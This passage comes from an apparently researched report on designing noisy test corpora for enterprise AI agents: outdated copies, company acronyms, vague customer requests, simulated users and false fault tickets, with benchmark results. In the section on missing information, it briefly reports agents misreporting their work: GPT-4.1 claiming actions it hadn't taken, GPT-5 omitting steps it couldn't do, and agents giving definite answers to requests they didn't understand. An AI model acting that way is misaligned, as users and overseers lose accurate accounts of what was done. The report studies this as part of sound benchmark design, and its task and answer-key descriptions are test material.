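The researchers did not compare results with and without the noise. They varied only the number of documents, from 5,000 to the full corpus, and found that keyword and vector search both missed more of the needed documents as the corpus grew. The results therefore don't show whether the noise lowered any of the scores, which of the four kinds did the most harm, or whether it hurt keyword search less than the agent. Misfiling should have little effect on keyword and vector search, which rank documents by their text, but it could easily mislead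 an agent that navigates by folder. The agent's eight-point deficit might shrink in a tidy corpus, and one extra run without the noise would have shown whether it does.

*ContextNest* (2026) makes such a comparison starting with only six documents. It adds an archived version of each that differs in five facts, and asks 30 questions, one for each changed fact. It runs the same keyword search once with the archived versions and once without them.

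### Correcting the answer key

In a corpus of this size, an unrelated file may happen to answer a question as well as the intended one. Before publishing the questions, Sun and colleagues ran each one through three search systems and pooled the documents they found. Three language-model judges then labelled each document as required, relevant but unnecessary, or unhelpful. The researchers had written more questions than they needed, so they could drop those whose answer key turned out to be wrong. This filtering makes the key more reliable but probably also removes some of the messiest cases, in which several documents overlap.

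When a new system finds a document that isn't in the key, the judges vote on whether it belongs there, and accepted corrections go into the next version. The leaderboard keeps the original key so that early and late entries remain comparable. Sun and colleagues run the leaderboard, and most of them work at Onyx, an AI software company whose own product came first with 72.4. OpenAI's file search scored 61.0. These scores combine correctness and completeness, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the table. The documents, questions and grading code are public, so competitors can at least check the results.

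### How closely Redwood resembles a real company

Sun and colleagues compared the invented documents with some of Onyx's own by measuring the similarity between embeddings within each collection. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 in both collections, and 0.69 in a collection of public web pages. A search at Redwood should therefore return about as many confusingly similar documents as one at Onyx. The collections matched less well on documents about different topics, whose average similarity was 0.50 at Redwood and 0.36 at Onyx. The researchers think this is because the model has difficulty inventing the peripheral material that real companies accumulate.

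This comparison can't validate the doses. Text embeddings don't reveal whether a file is in the wrong folder, and the researchers don't report how many of Onyx's documents are misfiled or out of date, which are the figures a builder would need. Onyx is also only one company, in the same line of business as Redwood.

The researchers list several flaws in the documents. When a value should be arbitrary, language models fall back on familiar patterns, so timestamps tend to be numbers like 123456789 and many companies have names like "ACME". A search system could use these patterns as clues, though a real archive wouldn't contain them. Chat threads are too long and too focused. Some files also ended up in the wrong place by accident, such as code reviews outside any project folder, so the true share of misplaced files is higher than 8% by an unknown amount.

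The corpus also varies very little in layout, because every document is a flat list of fields and values. Emails have no nested replies and wiki pages have no embedded tables. A builder who wants to test agents on varied layouts or scans would have to add that noise separately.

### Runs with and without noise

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, compared clean and damaged documents, though with single questions rather than agents. They turned a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects into short reference articles, and a language model wrote 12 damaged versions of each article. Five models answered 700 of the exam questions. For each question, a search supplied five articles, either all clean or all with the same kind of damage.

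With clean articles, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 99.7% of the questions correctly. Articles that gave a false answer in an authoritative tone lowered this to about 75%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 98.6% to about 27%, which is worse than the 42.3% it scored with no articles. Opus's score fell by less than four points when the articles contained wrong digits, but those articles still named the correct option.

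These are close to worst-case results, because the search had no correct article to find. When Yang and colleagues let Opus search the clean and damaged versions together, it scored 95.0%, even though about four fifths of the retrieved articles were damaged. Real archives usually contain the right document somewhere, so the 95.0% result is a better guide to them.

The finding on irrelevant material is harder to trust. The researchers replaced the articles with uninformative filler and report that this lowered scores by at most five points. But Llama scored about 94% with the filler and only 42.3% with no articles. If the filler had been uninformative, the two scores should have been similar, so it probably still contained many of the answers.

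In *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested noise on an actual agent, which installs software projects and can look up advice from earlier installations. They added 1,770 artificial pieces of advice to 600 real ones. Some repeated real advice but attached it to a different software version. Others combined the symptoms of one problem with the solution to another, or replaced concrete steps with vague ones such as "check the Python version".

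The agent attempted 100 projects in each condition. When a language model chose the best three of ten search results, the noise reduced successful installations from 92 to 88. When the agent received the top three results directly, the number fell from 86 to 81. The agent succeeded on 82 projects with no advice, so the noisy collection did not help without the selection step.

These losses are small for a collection that was three quarters noise. But Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once, and a difference of four or five projects could be partly due to chance. The selection step was also easier because only the real advice came with a record of how often it had worked. Office documents rarely have such a record, so the losses might be larger for an agent searching the insurer's folders.

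### Why outdated copies are difficult

An outdated copy is harder to reject than an irrelevant file because it closely resembles the right document. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note saying that a service runs on port 8000 and a later one saying port 8080. Changing a number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so notes that contradicted the original were, on average, more similar to it than notes that rephrased it. No similarity threshold can remove the contradictions and keep the harmless duplicates. In *StaleBench* (2026), which stores several versions of the same fact, the search returned an outdated version 53% of the time.

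*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that adding dates to outdated evidence changed models' answers very little, but large models responded almost perfectly when the text explicitly stated when the evidence stopped applying. The builder can use this to set the difficulty. If last year's guideline is marked "replaced on 1 January 2026", it should do little harm. If it has only a date at the top, many agents will probably use it. If nothing shows which version is current, the correct outcome is for the agent to report the conflict.

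Models often fail to recognise that documents contradict each other. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnterpriseRAG*, a separate test with a similar name, using questions from the logs of working search systems. In 309 cases with contradictory documents, the best of 13 models recognised 44.3% of the conflicts. All 13 did better on tasks whose instructions said how to handle contradictions, so a builder should keep those instructions the same in the clean and noisy versions. Natural conflicts were rare in the logs, so the researchers added artificial ones. They found the two kinds about equally difficult, which is some reassurance for builders who plant their own.

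People also miss planted contradictions. In *ContraGen*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick a factual sentence in an invented company document, write a confident statement that contradicts it, and blend that statement into the same document or another one. They rejected the result if the text became noticeably less fluent. Human reviewers detected contradictions in only 54% of cases. A builder therefore can't rely on proofreading to find the conflicts in a corpus, and needs the log of changes.

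How many outdated copies to add depends on what the agent can search. LinkedIn's support agent searches only the latest snapshot of the company's help pages, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), so a test that filled its results with old versions would be harder than its real job. If the insurer's agent searches a shared drive where nobody deletes anything, the builder should count the old versions on that drive and add them to the test data at the same rate.

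## Replacing terms with acronyms and house jargon

An agent can also miss the right file because of the file's wording. The base corpus might say that Calder's "certificate of insurance", the page a firm shows its customers as proof of cover, is on file. A real underwriter would probably write "COI on file". Sutradhar and colleagues list an organisation's jargon as one of the things that make company data hard to use, so a realistic corpus needs some of it. An acronym counts as surface noise if the agent can still work out what it means, and as information loss otherwise.

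### Four kinds of acronym

| Acronym | Example at the insurer | Is the task still solvable? | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | "GL" for general liability | Yes | Reads it correctly without a lookup |
| Company-only, with a definition in the corpus | "OFR" for open-flame roofing, which the underwriting glossary explains | Yes, if the agent's tools can reach the definition | Looks it up before relying on it |
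| Company-only, with no definition | "OFR" after the builder deletes the glossary entry | Yes, if other evidence gives the answer or the answer key accepts a question or a report | Looks for other evidence, then asks or reports the gap |
| Two meanings | "COI" for certificate of insurance or conflict of interest | Yes, if the context settles the meaning or the answer key accepts a question | Checks the context and asks if both meanings still fit |

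Suppose Calder's record contains the entry "OFR: N". The agent can tell from the glossary that the firm uses no open flame. If it has no glossary, it can still reach the answer "eligible" by asking Dana whether the firm uses torches.

A term without a written definition may still be clear from how people use it. *X-SYNTH* (Raghavan, Nychis and Murty, 2026) describes a salesperson who received an email titled "Create FZ for PO". Claude Opus 4.6 flagged both abbreviations as unknown, then reported that there was nothing to file. The vendor's own system inferred from 47 earlier interactions that FZ meant "Formal Zone", the company's term for a new sales opportunity, and from past messages that PO meant purchase order. This is a single case from a company with a product to sell, and the task only allowed the model to propose opportunities or none. It still shows a failure that a test should catch,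 where an agent notices that it doesn't understand a request but gives a definite answer anyway.

The context has to show which meaning of COI is intended. "COI received from broker, 3 March" could mean that the broker sent Calder's certificate or that the broker declared a family connection to Dana. An attached page with a policy number would show that it means the certificate. Doctors have the same problem with MS, which can stand for multiple sclerosis, mental status or morphine sulfate. Hier, Carrithers and colleagues point out in *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) that models can often choose the right meaning from context, but not when the context is unclear or incomplete. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) handles such cases by having the model choose from a dictionary of every valid expansion of an acronym.

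### From glossary to change log

The builder starts with a glossary. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) recommends that each entry contain an expansion, a definition, a scope, the source passage, a version and an owner. The scope matters because an acronym such as DISCH can mean different locations on different air-handling units. For a test, the builder should also record which of the four kinds the acronym belongs to and which tasks depend on it.

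The short forms should resemble ones that people invent. *Columbo* (Cai, Sheen and Doan, 2025) studied how accurately a model expands abbreviated column names in databases. An earlier dataset had abbreviated names by randomly dropping, shuffling or replacing letters, so that "area" could become "r". Giving the model more context and a set of rules raised its accuracy on these names only from 81.5% to 85.2%. On names that people had abbreviated, accuracy rose from 63.2–73.8% to 87.6–93.3%, depending on the dataset. Random abbreviations would therefore make a test difficult in a way that real files are not. *Columbo* requires the letters of a short form to appear in the full term in the same order, which is a sensible minimum for a builder too. The builder should also check that the new acronym doesn't already occur in the corpus with another meaning, unless the ambiguity is intentional.

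If the builder shortens only the terms that tasks depend on, the agent will be able to tell from the acronyms which facts matter, so some unimportant terms need short forms as well. Dana's messages should keep the full terms, because a customer wouldn't know the insurer's shorthand. The builder should also leave names that the tools rely on, such as database columns, unchanged unless the tools change too.

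The substitution rate should come from real files where possible. Hier and colleagues used GPT-4 to standardise 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic. The model expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note, or about one every 400 characters. The standard deviation was 9.1, so a test with 16 abbreviations in every note would be too uniform.

The builder then decides where, if anywhere, the full term still appears, such as at first use, in a glossary or only in an old email. To remove it completely, the builder has to search everything the agent can read, including file names, attachments and tool descriptions. The log should record the original words, the replacement, the document's author and the glossary version, along with the usual location and random seed.

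### A search that finds 60 of 100 documents

Suppose 100 of the insurer's documents mention a certificate of insurance, and the builder replaces every mention with "COI" in 40 of them. A search that matches only the full term can then find at most 60 of the documents, no matter how many results it returns.

The damage depends on the task. If the agent has to list every contractor with a certificate on file, and each document covers one contractor, it will miss 40 of them, and the search results won't show that the list is incomplete. If the task depends on one particular document, the builder has to check whether it is among the 40. If any of the 100 documents would do, the substitution has no effect.

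An agent can recover the missing documents by looking up "certificate of insurance" in the glossary, finding COI and searching again. The first search finds 60 documents and the second finds the other 40. A search system can do this automatically through query expansion, which adds related terms to the query. *Telco-oRAG* (2025), a system for questions about telecommunications, adds the full forms of abbreviations and the definitions of technical terms before it searches. *ReSearch* (Sun, Wen and Yang, 2026) adds the full forms to the documents instead, so that a search engine for Earth science data stores "MODIS" as "MODIS (Moderate Resolution Imaging Spectroradiometer)".

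Query expansion works less well for acronyms with two meanings. If another 25 files use COI for conflict of interest, the expanded search returns 125 files, and the agent has to recognise that a fifth of them are irrelevant.

A rate of 40% can also produce a much easier test. Suppose each of the 100 documents mentions the certificate five times, and the builder shortens each mention independently with 40% probability. The full term then disappears from only about 1% of documents (0.4 to the fifth power), and the original search still finds about 99 documents. The builder should therefore record in the log whether the rate applies to documents or to mentions.

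### Why keyword and vector search fail differently

Keyword search compares strings of letters, so it doesn't match "open-flame roofing" to "OFR". But a search for "OFR" finds every file that contains it, even if only the company uses the acronym. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tests BM25, a standard formula for ranking keyword matches, and attributes its success on company questions to the precise terms in those questions. BM25 stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of vector search even on reworded questions. If the documents use an acronym and the question doesn't, BM25 loses this advantage because they no longer share the term.

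Vector search depends on what the embedding model learned from public text. COI probably appears often in that text, and the model may connect it with certificates of insurance, although the search may also return files on conflicts of interest. OFR probably never appears there as an acronym for open-flame roofing, so the embedding depends mostly on the surrounding words. The search may return general files about roofing and rank the right one too low, even if the query contains "OFR". *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) combines both kinds of search partly because embeddings can do worse on rare acronyms and new terms.

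An agent may find the right file but be unable to interpret it. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) recommends combined search or a dictionary for terms that the embedding model can't handle, and a list of terms in the prompt for those that the language model can't interpret. Without such a list, an agent could retrieve every file that contains OFR and still be unable to tell whether "OFR: N" counts for or against Calder.

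### How much abbreviations cost

Sun, Wen and Yang measured the effect on search by running the same 14 queries with and without the expansions in the stored text. Without them, the first ten results of a keyword search contained 5% of the relevant datasets on average, against 12% with them. For vector search, the figures were 2% and 6%. In the first 100 results, the figures were nearly equal, at 31% and 32% for keyword search and 25% and 27% for vector search. Abbreviations in this test mostly pushed the right datasets further down the list, which would hurt an agent that reads only ten results. The evidence is thin because, with 14 queries, a single query that went from finding none of its relevant datasets to finding all of them would raise the average by seven points, as much as the whole improvement in keyword search.

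The best evidence on agents comes from *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. The agent knew the business terms but not the table and column names, and its instructions forbade it to look them up in the database's catalogue. In one version, the researchers replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code such as "c_06e4c". In some runs, the agent had a lookup tool that, like a glossary, gave the table and column for each business term. The table shows the percentage of 135 questions that two models answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

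| Names in the database | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no lookup | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with lookup | Qwen3.5-27B, no lookup | Qwen3.5-27B, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8 | 88.4 | 51.6 | 64.2 |
| Codes | 22.2 | 87.4 | 14.8 | 60.7 |
| Codes, with some descriptions still using the old names | 0 | 84.4 | 0 | 37.5 |

The codes lowered Gemini's score by one point when it had the lookup and by 54.6 points when it didn't. This suggests that unfamiliar names do little harm to a capable agent that can look them up, so a test of company jargon should report results separately for terms with and without a definition.

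The 22.2% success rate is also too high for names with no definition at all, because some descriptions contained sample queries that gave away the new names. On the 24 questions without such a leak, the agent failed in all 72 runs. A builder who wants to remove a definition completely could easily overlook this kind of leak.

The last row shows the effect of changing a term in one place but not another. Only 213 of the 2,312 descriptions still used old names, but Qwen's score with the lookup fell to 37.5%. A version of the Gemini agent with a different tool had a smaller loss, and Khoeurn and colleagues traced about half of it to old names that the agent had copied from the descriptions. At the insurer, a glossary that still lists last year's acronyms could do similar damage, and the builder should log it as a contradiction.

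Real acronyms should be easier to interpret than these codes because their letters hint at the full term. Cai and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which abbreviated column names lowered accuracy by 10.54% when models turned questions into database queries, and by 3.83% when they answered questions from tables. Those models are old, and neither study tested an agent on ordinary office documents, so the drop in accuracy for an agent that reads the insurer's files could be well outside this range.

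Tests that imitate real notes often change several things at once. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on the same patient measurements, presented as structured data, in a fixed sentence, and in wording taken from real medical notes. Performance dropped with the realistic wording, but those versions were also two to three times as long, so the drop can't be attributed to abbreviations alone.

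### Matching abbreviations to authors

People differ in how much they abbreviate. *SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) used GPT-5 to write 500 notes by invented Australian general practitioners. The invented doctors differ in how much they write, how often and in what style they abbreviate, how they organise a note and how many typos they make. One rushed note covers a skin infection in 29 lines, with "ECE" for early childhood educator and "1-2/52" for one to two weeks. A 68-line note about an ankle sprain also uses shorthand, but records in some detail why the doctor didn't order a scan and how the patient reacted.

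The insurer's builder should do the same with its invented underwriters, because spreading the acronym evenly among them changes which documents the agent can find. Suppose four underwriters each wrote 25 of the 100 documents about certificates, and they use COI in 24, 12, 3 and 1 of them. A search for the full term still finds the other 60, but only one of those is by the first underwriter and 24 are by the last. With an even spread, it would find about 15 from each. If the first underwriter handles all the roofing firms, an agent that searches for the full term will miss almost all the documents about roofers, but may notice no problem when asked about restaurants.

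The author can also be the best clue to what an ambiguous acronym means. If the underwriters use COI for certificates of insurance and the compliance officer uses it for conflicts of interest, the agent can work out the meaning from the sender. A program that substitutes terms without regard to the author would remove this clue and could make some tasks unsolvable.

*SynGP500* is more useful for its design than for its abbreviation and typo rates. Songsiritat did not have the ethics approval needed to compare the notes with real ones, and reports no rates for individual doctors. The reported overall typo rate is 0.83% (2,032 typos in 245,271 words), but 500 notes at the reported average of 606 words would total about 303,000 words, which would make the rate 0.67%.

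GPT-5 also wrote the shorthand directly, so there is no version with the full terms to check it against. The paper expands "C/O" as "chief complaint", but doctors normally use it for "complains of", and another note uses "CC" for the chief complaint. A test builder can avoid doubt about what an abbreviation means by generating each document with the full terms first, then shortening them according to its author's habits.

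## Making customer descriptions vague or incomplete

Customers leave facts out as well as abbreviating them. Dana, for example, writes only, "We do roofs and some other outside jobs and need insurance." The safer way to create messages like this is to choose which facts to leave out, then rewrite the message. If someone building the test data just asked a language model to make Dana vague, nobody would know which facts were missing or whether the task was still solvable.

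### From a list of facts to a vaguer message

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automate this procedure for office work, coding and tool use. A language model lists the separate facts in the original request and gives each one two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could work out the right one. The two combine into a priority:

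priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Dana's revenue has a criticality of 1, because a wrong figure can reverse the decision, and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. The absence of open flame is just as critical, but its guessability is 0.5 because roofers rarely need torches for shingles, so its priority is 0.5. The number of employees has a priority of 0 because the guideline doesn't mention it.

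The builder then removes one or more of the high-priority facts. Pu and colleagues do this in three ways, which they illustrate with a request to format a spreadsheet.

| Method | Colour of the header cells | Dana's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "$2.4 million last year" |
| Delete | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Vague phrase | "a specific shade of blue" | "a few million last year" |
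| Generic phrase | "an appropriate color" | "normal for a firm our size" |

In a trial on about 230 altered office tasks, vague phrases lowered an agent's success rate more than deletions or generic phrases did. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, solved 29.6% of tasks with deletions, 27.5% with generic phrases and 19.2% with vague ones. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to notice missing information than to question a phrase like "the file", whose meaning it confidently assumes.

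Making a number vague matters only if the range of possible values crosses a limit. "Under three million" is vague but still puts Calder below the insurer's $3 million limit, while "a few million" could be above or below it. The underwriting rules in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) include limits of $5 million in annual payroll and 20 vehicles, so "a couple of vans" would be as good as an exact count. The builder should therefore write down the range of values each vague phrase could mean and compare it with every limit in the guidelines.

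The last step is to run an agent several times on each altered task. If it always fails, the missing fact was probably essential, and if it always succeeds, the fact was easy to infer. Pu and colleagues also check whether the alteration has produced a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", and an agent that lists everyone has fulfilled the request. Similarly, if Dana asks for liability and vehicle cover and the builder deletes the part about vehicles, the agent is right to deal with liability alone.

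The results of these trials depend on which agents take part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 coding tasks that Pu and colleagues had classed as impossible without the missing fact, and it did so without asking anyone. A builder who reuses such a list of tasks with a newer model should repeat the trials.

### Where the agent can still find the fact

Guessability puts facts the agent can look up and facts it can assume on the same scale, but a test should separate them. Pu and colleagues give a score of 0.5 to a fact the agent could discover by looking, such as the name of an input file, and a score of 1 to an obvious default. But an agent is right to look up Calder's industry code and wrong to assume its revenue. Recording where each removed fact still exists is more useful, because this determines what the agent should do.

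*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) uses this distinction to test in-car assistants. In one example, a driver wants to go to Paris and there are several routes. If the driver's stored preferences favour the fastest route, the agent should choose it without asking. If there is no stored preference, the agent should ask. If the route search returns "unknown", the agent should admit that it can't find a route. A needless question counts as a failure, because the agent's instructions require it to check its own sources first.

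Agents that handle one of these situations well may handle another badly. Claude Opus 4.6 handled 80% of ordinary tasks correctly in all three attempts, compared with 46% of ambiguous tasks and 48% of impossible ones. GPT-5 did worse on ordinary and ambiguous tasks, at 66% and 36%, but better on impossible ones, at 60%. Both models now have successors, but a single score for "missing information" would hide the same kind of difference in newer models. Most of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks came from acting too early. On impossible tasks, it tended not to mention a step it couldn't carry out, while the older GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it hadn't.

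At the insurer, the same sorting gives the following table.

| Missing fact | Where it still exists | What the agent should do | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry code | The table of codes | Look it up | Ask Dana, who has never heard of it |
| Kind of work ("We do roofs") | Dana's briefing | Ask Dana | Choose the code for roofing contractors |
| Revenue | Dana's briefing | Ask Dana | Assume that a firm with 14 employees is under the limit |
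| Use of open flame | Dana's briefing | Ask Dana | Assume that there is none |
| Revenue, after the builder also deletes it from Dana's briefing | Nowhere | Ask Dana, then report that the insurer can't decide yet | Invent a figure, or turn Calder down |

By "We do roofs," Dana could mean painting roofs, installing skylights, or installing roof trusses. The official Canadian definition, in Canadian Industry Statistics' *Roofing contractors*, includes firms that do either of the first two but excludes those that mainly install trusses. The agent needs to know which Dana means before it looks up the code.

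The same fact can move from one row to another. If the customer database also contains Calder's revenue, it is debatable whether the agent should still ask Dana, since the figure may be two years old. Kirmayr and colleagues have good reason to penalize needless questions, because such questions distract a driver. An insurer loses little when an agent confirms a figure, so its test could count these questions separately instead of failing the run.

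Unrecoverable facts need the most preparation. An agent can't know that Dana has no revenue figure until it asks her, so the answer key should require the question as well as the final report. The underwriting agent in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) is told not to fabricate facts and to flag missing ones for human review, and it can recommend accepting, declining or referring an application. For Calder, the agent should refer the case and report that the revenue figure is missing. It shouldn't recommend declining, because the firm may well qualify.

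The simulated user needs an instruction for this case too. Without one, the model playing Dana may make up a figure, and the task becomes solvable in a way that the answer key doesn't cover. In Pu and colleagues' work, the simulated user answers questions about the removed facts and otherwise leaves the matter to the agent's best judgement. That works when the fact is available, but when it is unrecoverable, it would encourage the agent to guess, which is the behaviour the test is supposed to catch. Dana could instead say that her accountant has the figures and is away until Monday.

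The insurer's table of doses sets the total at 88 facts removed from 66 tasks, but not the number for each of these rows. The proportions can come from the log of real inquiries, which shows whether the clerk looked up the missing fact, asked the customer for it or gave up.

### How much asking recovers

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when nobody answers the agent's questions. It has 48 computer tasks, each with a complete version and six degraded versions that blur or remove the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data is off limits). Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and run its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete information, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

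| Degraded information | Success when blurred (%) | Success when removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| Constraints | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues found that removing information does more damage than blurring it, the opposite of what Pu and colleagues found. The two teams probably mean different things by blurring. A phrase like "the file" gives the agent no more information than a deletion would, while Huang and colleagues' blurred requests leave a few reasonable readings, and the agent sometimes picks the right one. A builder should therefore record both that a phrase is vague and what it still reveals.

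The zero in the last row reflects the test's design more than the agents' ability. The agents finished the work in 77.5% of these runs, but the grading still enforced the rules that the researchers had removed. An agent that stopped to ask got no reply and could not finish. An agent could succeed only by obeying an unstated rule by luck, so these tasks are not solvable in the way a fair test requires. The insurer would make the same mistake if it deleted the open-flame rule from every guideline and then failed agents for ignoring it.

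The agents seldom asked questions. They did so in roughly one run in ten with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs with the fourth, NullClaw. Huang and colleagues estimate the value of a reply by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. These estimates are probably too high because they assume the reply restores everything, including facts the agent didn't ask about.

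Pu and colleagues gave their agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On 100 tool-use tasks, the average success rate of five models fell from 96% to 44% when facts were missing, and rose to 73% when the agents could ask for them. The drop was this large partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that three of the models could solve in the complete version, and half of the altered versions they selected were ones that an agent had failed in every trial.

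Agents that asked more questions did not always gain more. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and gained 32 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73%, with fewer questions each time, and gained 31. The description of the user also affected how much agents asked. When the instructions described someone waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs and passed 64.9% of the intermediate checks. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 and passed 56.0%. The description of the user is therefore another instruction to keep the same in the clean and noisy versions of a test.

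### Underwriters who reveal two facts at a time

The UNDERWRITE test withholds facts through the simulated user's behaviour rather than by editing a message. GPT-4.1 plays a junior underwriter at an invented insurer who needs the agent's help with an application. According to *Building the benchmark* (2025) by Snorkel AI, the company behind the test, the underwriter knows roughly what an applicant would put in a short online form or email. This is a sensible way to choose the missing facts because it is based on how the information reaches the insurer.

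The limit of two facts per reply controls how incomplete the answers are. An agent could learn Calder's revenue and the absence of open flame from a single reply if it asked for both. If it asks Dana's underwriter to "tell me about the company", it may get only the location and the number of employees. The limit is the same for every underwriter, though, so the test doesn't include underwriters who answer in full or who need three reminders.

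Sometimes the agent has to look something up before it knows what to ask. To decide whether an applicant is a small business under US rules, it must find the applicant's industry code in an old version of the classification, then check whether the limit for that industry is based on revenue or employees. For roofing contractors, the limit is $19 million in revenue, according to GovAlpha's *238160*, a reference page named after the industry code. A firm with 14 employees would need about $1.4 million in revenue per employee to exceed that, so an agent that assumed the firm was small without asking its revenue would almost certainly be right. The same guess is risky with Calder's insurer, whose limit is $3 million, or about $214,000 per employee. Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026) describes a proposal to revise the official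 limits, so the test needs its own fixed copy of them.

Experienced underwriters reviewed the tasks and the invented applicants for realism. They accepted 55% in the first round and 88% after Dsouza and colleagues revised the generator. The developers hadn't expected that a task could be realistic for one applicant and pointless for another. The final test contains only accepted tasks. The reviewers also read sample conversations, and the developers adjusted the simulated underwriter until the reviewers accepted more than 90% of the conversations. These figures measure plausibility, not how often real underwriters leave out these facts.

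Thirteen models attempted 300 tasks. The last column counts the questions to which the underwriter replied "I do not know".

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Unanswerable questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 | 83.3 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.7 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 73.3 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 1.61 |
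| GPT-5 Mini | 71.7 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 | 1.13 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.7 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.0 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.0 | 0.29 |

Dsouza and colleagues give the top score as 90.3% in their table but 88.3% in their text. The difference is six tasks out of 300 and doesn't affect the ranking. All of these models are from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

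The last column shows that some agents ask many questions but choose them poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about ten times as many unanswerable questions as Claude Haiku 4.5 and still scored lower. In an earlier round of the test, Snorkel AI found a model that averaged seven exchanges with the underwriter but got only about 55% of the tasks right. The number of unanswerable questions works as a measure of bad questions only because the missing facts in UNDERWRITE are recoverable. In a test with unrecoverable facts, the right question would often get the reply "I do not know."

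These scores don't measure how much the missing facts hurt performance, because every model faced the same reticent underwriter. Sonnet may have failed a tenth of the tasks because it didn't get the facts, or because it misapplied the rules once it had them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost always right when the insurer's rules led to an unsurprising answer, but only 66% of the time when the answer was most surprising. Some of the weaker models also stopped early, and GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 each left about 24% of their tasks unfinished. A control would be simple to add: run the same 300 tasks with the underwriter giving the whole profile in the first message.

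### Reports of faults that don't exist

A customer can also report a problem that doesn't exist. Dana might write that her certificate of insurance has expired when it is valid until March. The agent should check and tell her that nothing is wrong, and this may be harder if her message doesn't say which certificate she means.

Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaulT-Bench* with agents that troubleshoot computer networks. The networks are emulated but run real routing software, and an agent can inspect them with 22 tools. In 72 of the 200 scenarios, the network is healthy and the user's ticket reports a fault that doesn't exist. The researchers rewrote each of these tickets by hand in five styles and kept the network the same, which makes this a paired design.

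The samples below come from one scenario, in which users complain about their gateway, the router address that connects their computers to the rest of the network. The number of checkable details, such as device names and addresses, is averaged over all 72 tickets.

| Version | Sample wording | How it differs | Checkable details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "suspect router4's LAN interface is flapping or overloaded" | Technical, suggests a cause | 3.2 |
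| Naive | "The router port our site hangs off is obviously failing" | Non-technical, certain of the cause | 2.1 |
| Naive-unsure | "must be going wrong, but I don't know what" | Naive without the certainty | 2.1 |
| No detail | "Could someone look at whatever handles the gateway" | Naive-unsure without names or addresses | 0.0 |
| Novice | "that's all I know, sorry" | Non-technical, apologetic, gives no cause | 1.9 |
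| Novice-confident | "frankly it should be enough" | Novice with a demanding tone | 1.9 |

Three agents attempted every ticket. Claude Code and SADE, which adds troubleshooting playbooks, both run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, runs on GPT-5. A language model graded each diagnosis from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for correctness and 30% for the explanation. Some runs used up their 20 turns without giving a diagnosis, and Tseng and colleagues left these out of the means. The last column below counts them as zero.

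| Version | Mean score, answered runs | False diagnoses, answered runs | No answer | Mean score with no answer as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.820 | 17% | 5% | 0.78 |
| Naive | 0.820 | 16% | 9% | 0.75 |
| Novice | 0.675 | 31% | 11% | 0.60 |
| Novice-confident | 0.714 | 28% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Naive-unsure | 0.638 | 35% | 19% | 0.52 |
| No detail | 0.497 | 47% | 22% | 0.39 |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies two rounded figures, the published mean and the share of runs that produced an answer. Zero is also a harsh score for an unanswered run, since giving no answer may do less harm than sending an engineer to repair a healthy router. But leaving these runs out favours the vague tickets, because the agents gave up on those much more often. With unanswered runs included, tickets without detail score half as much as standard ones.

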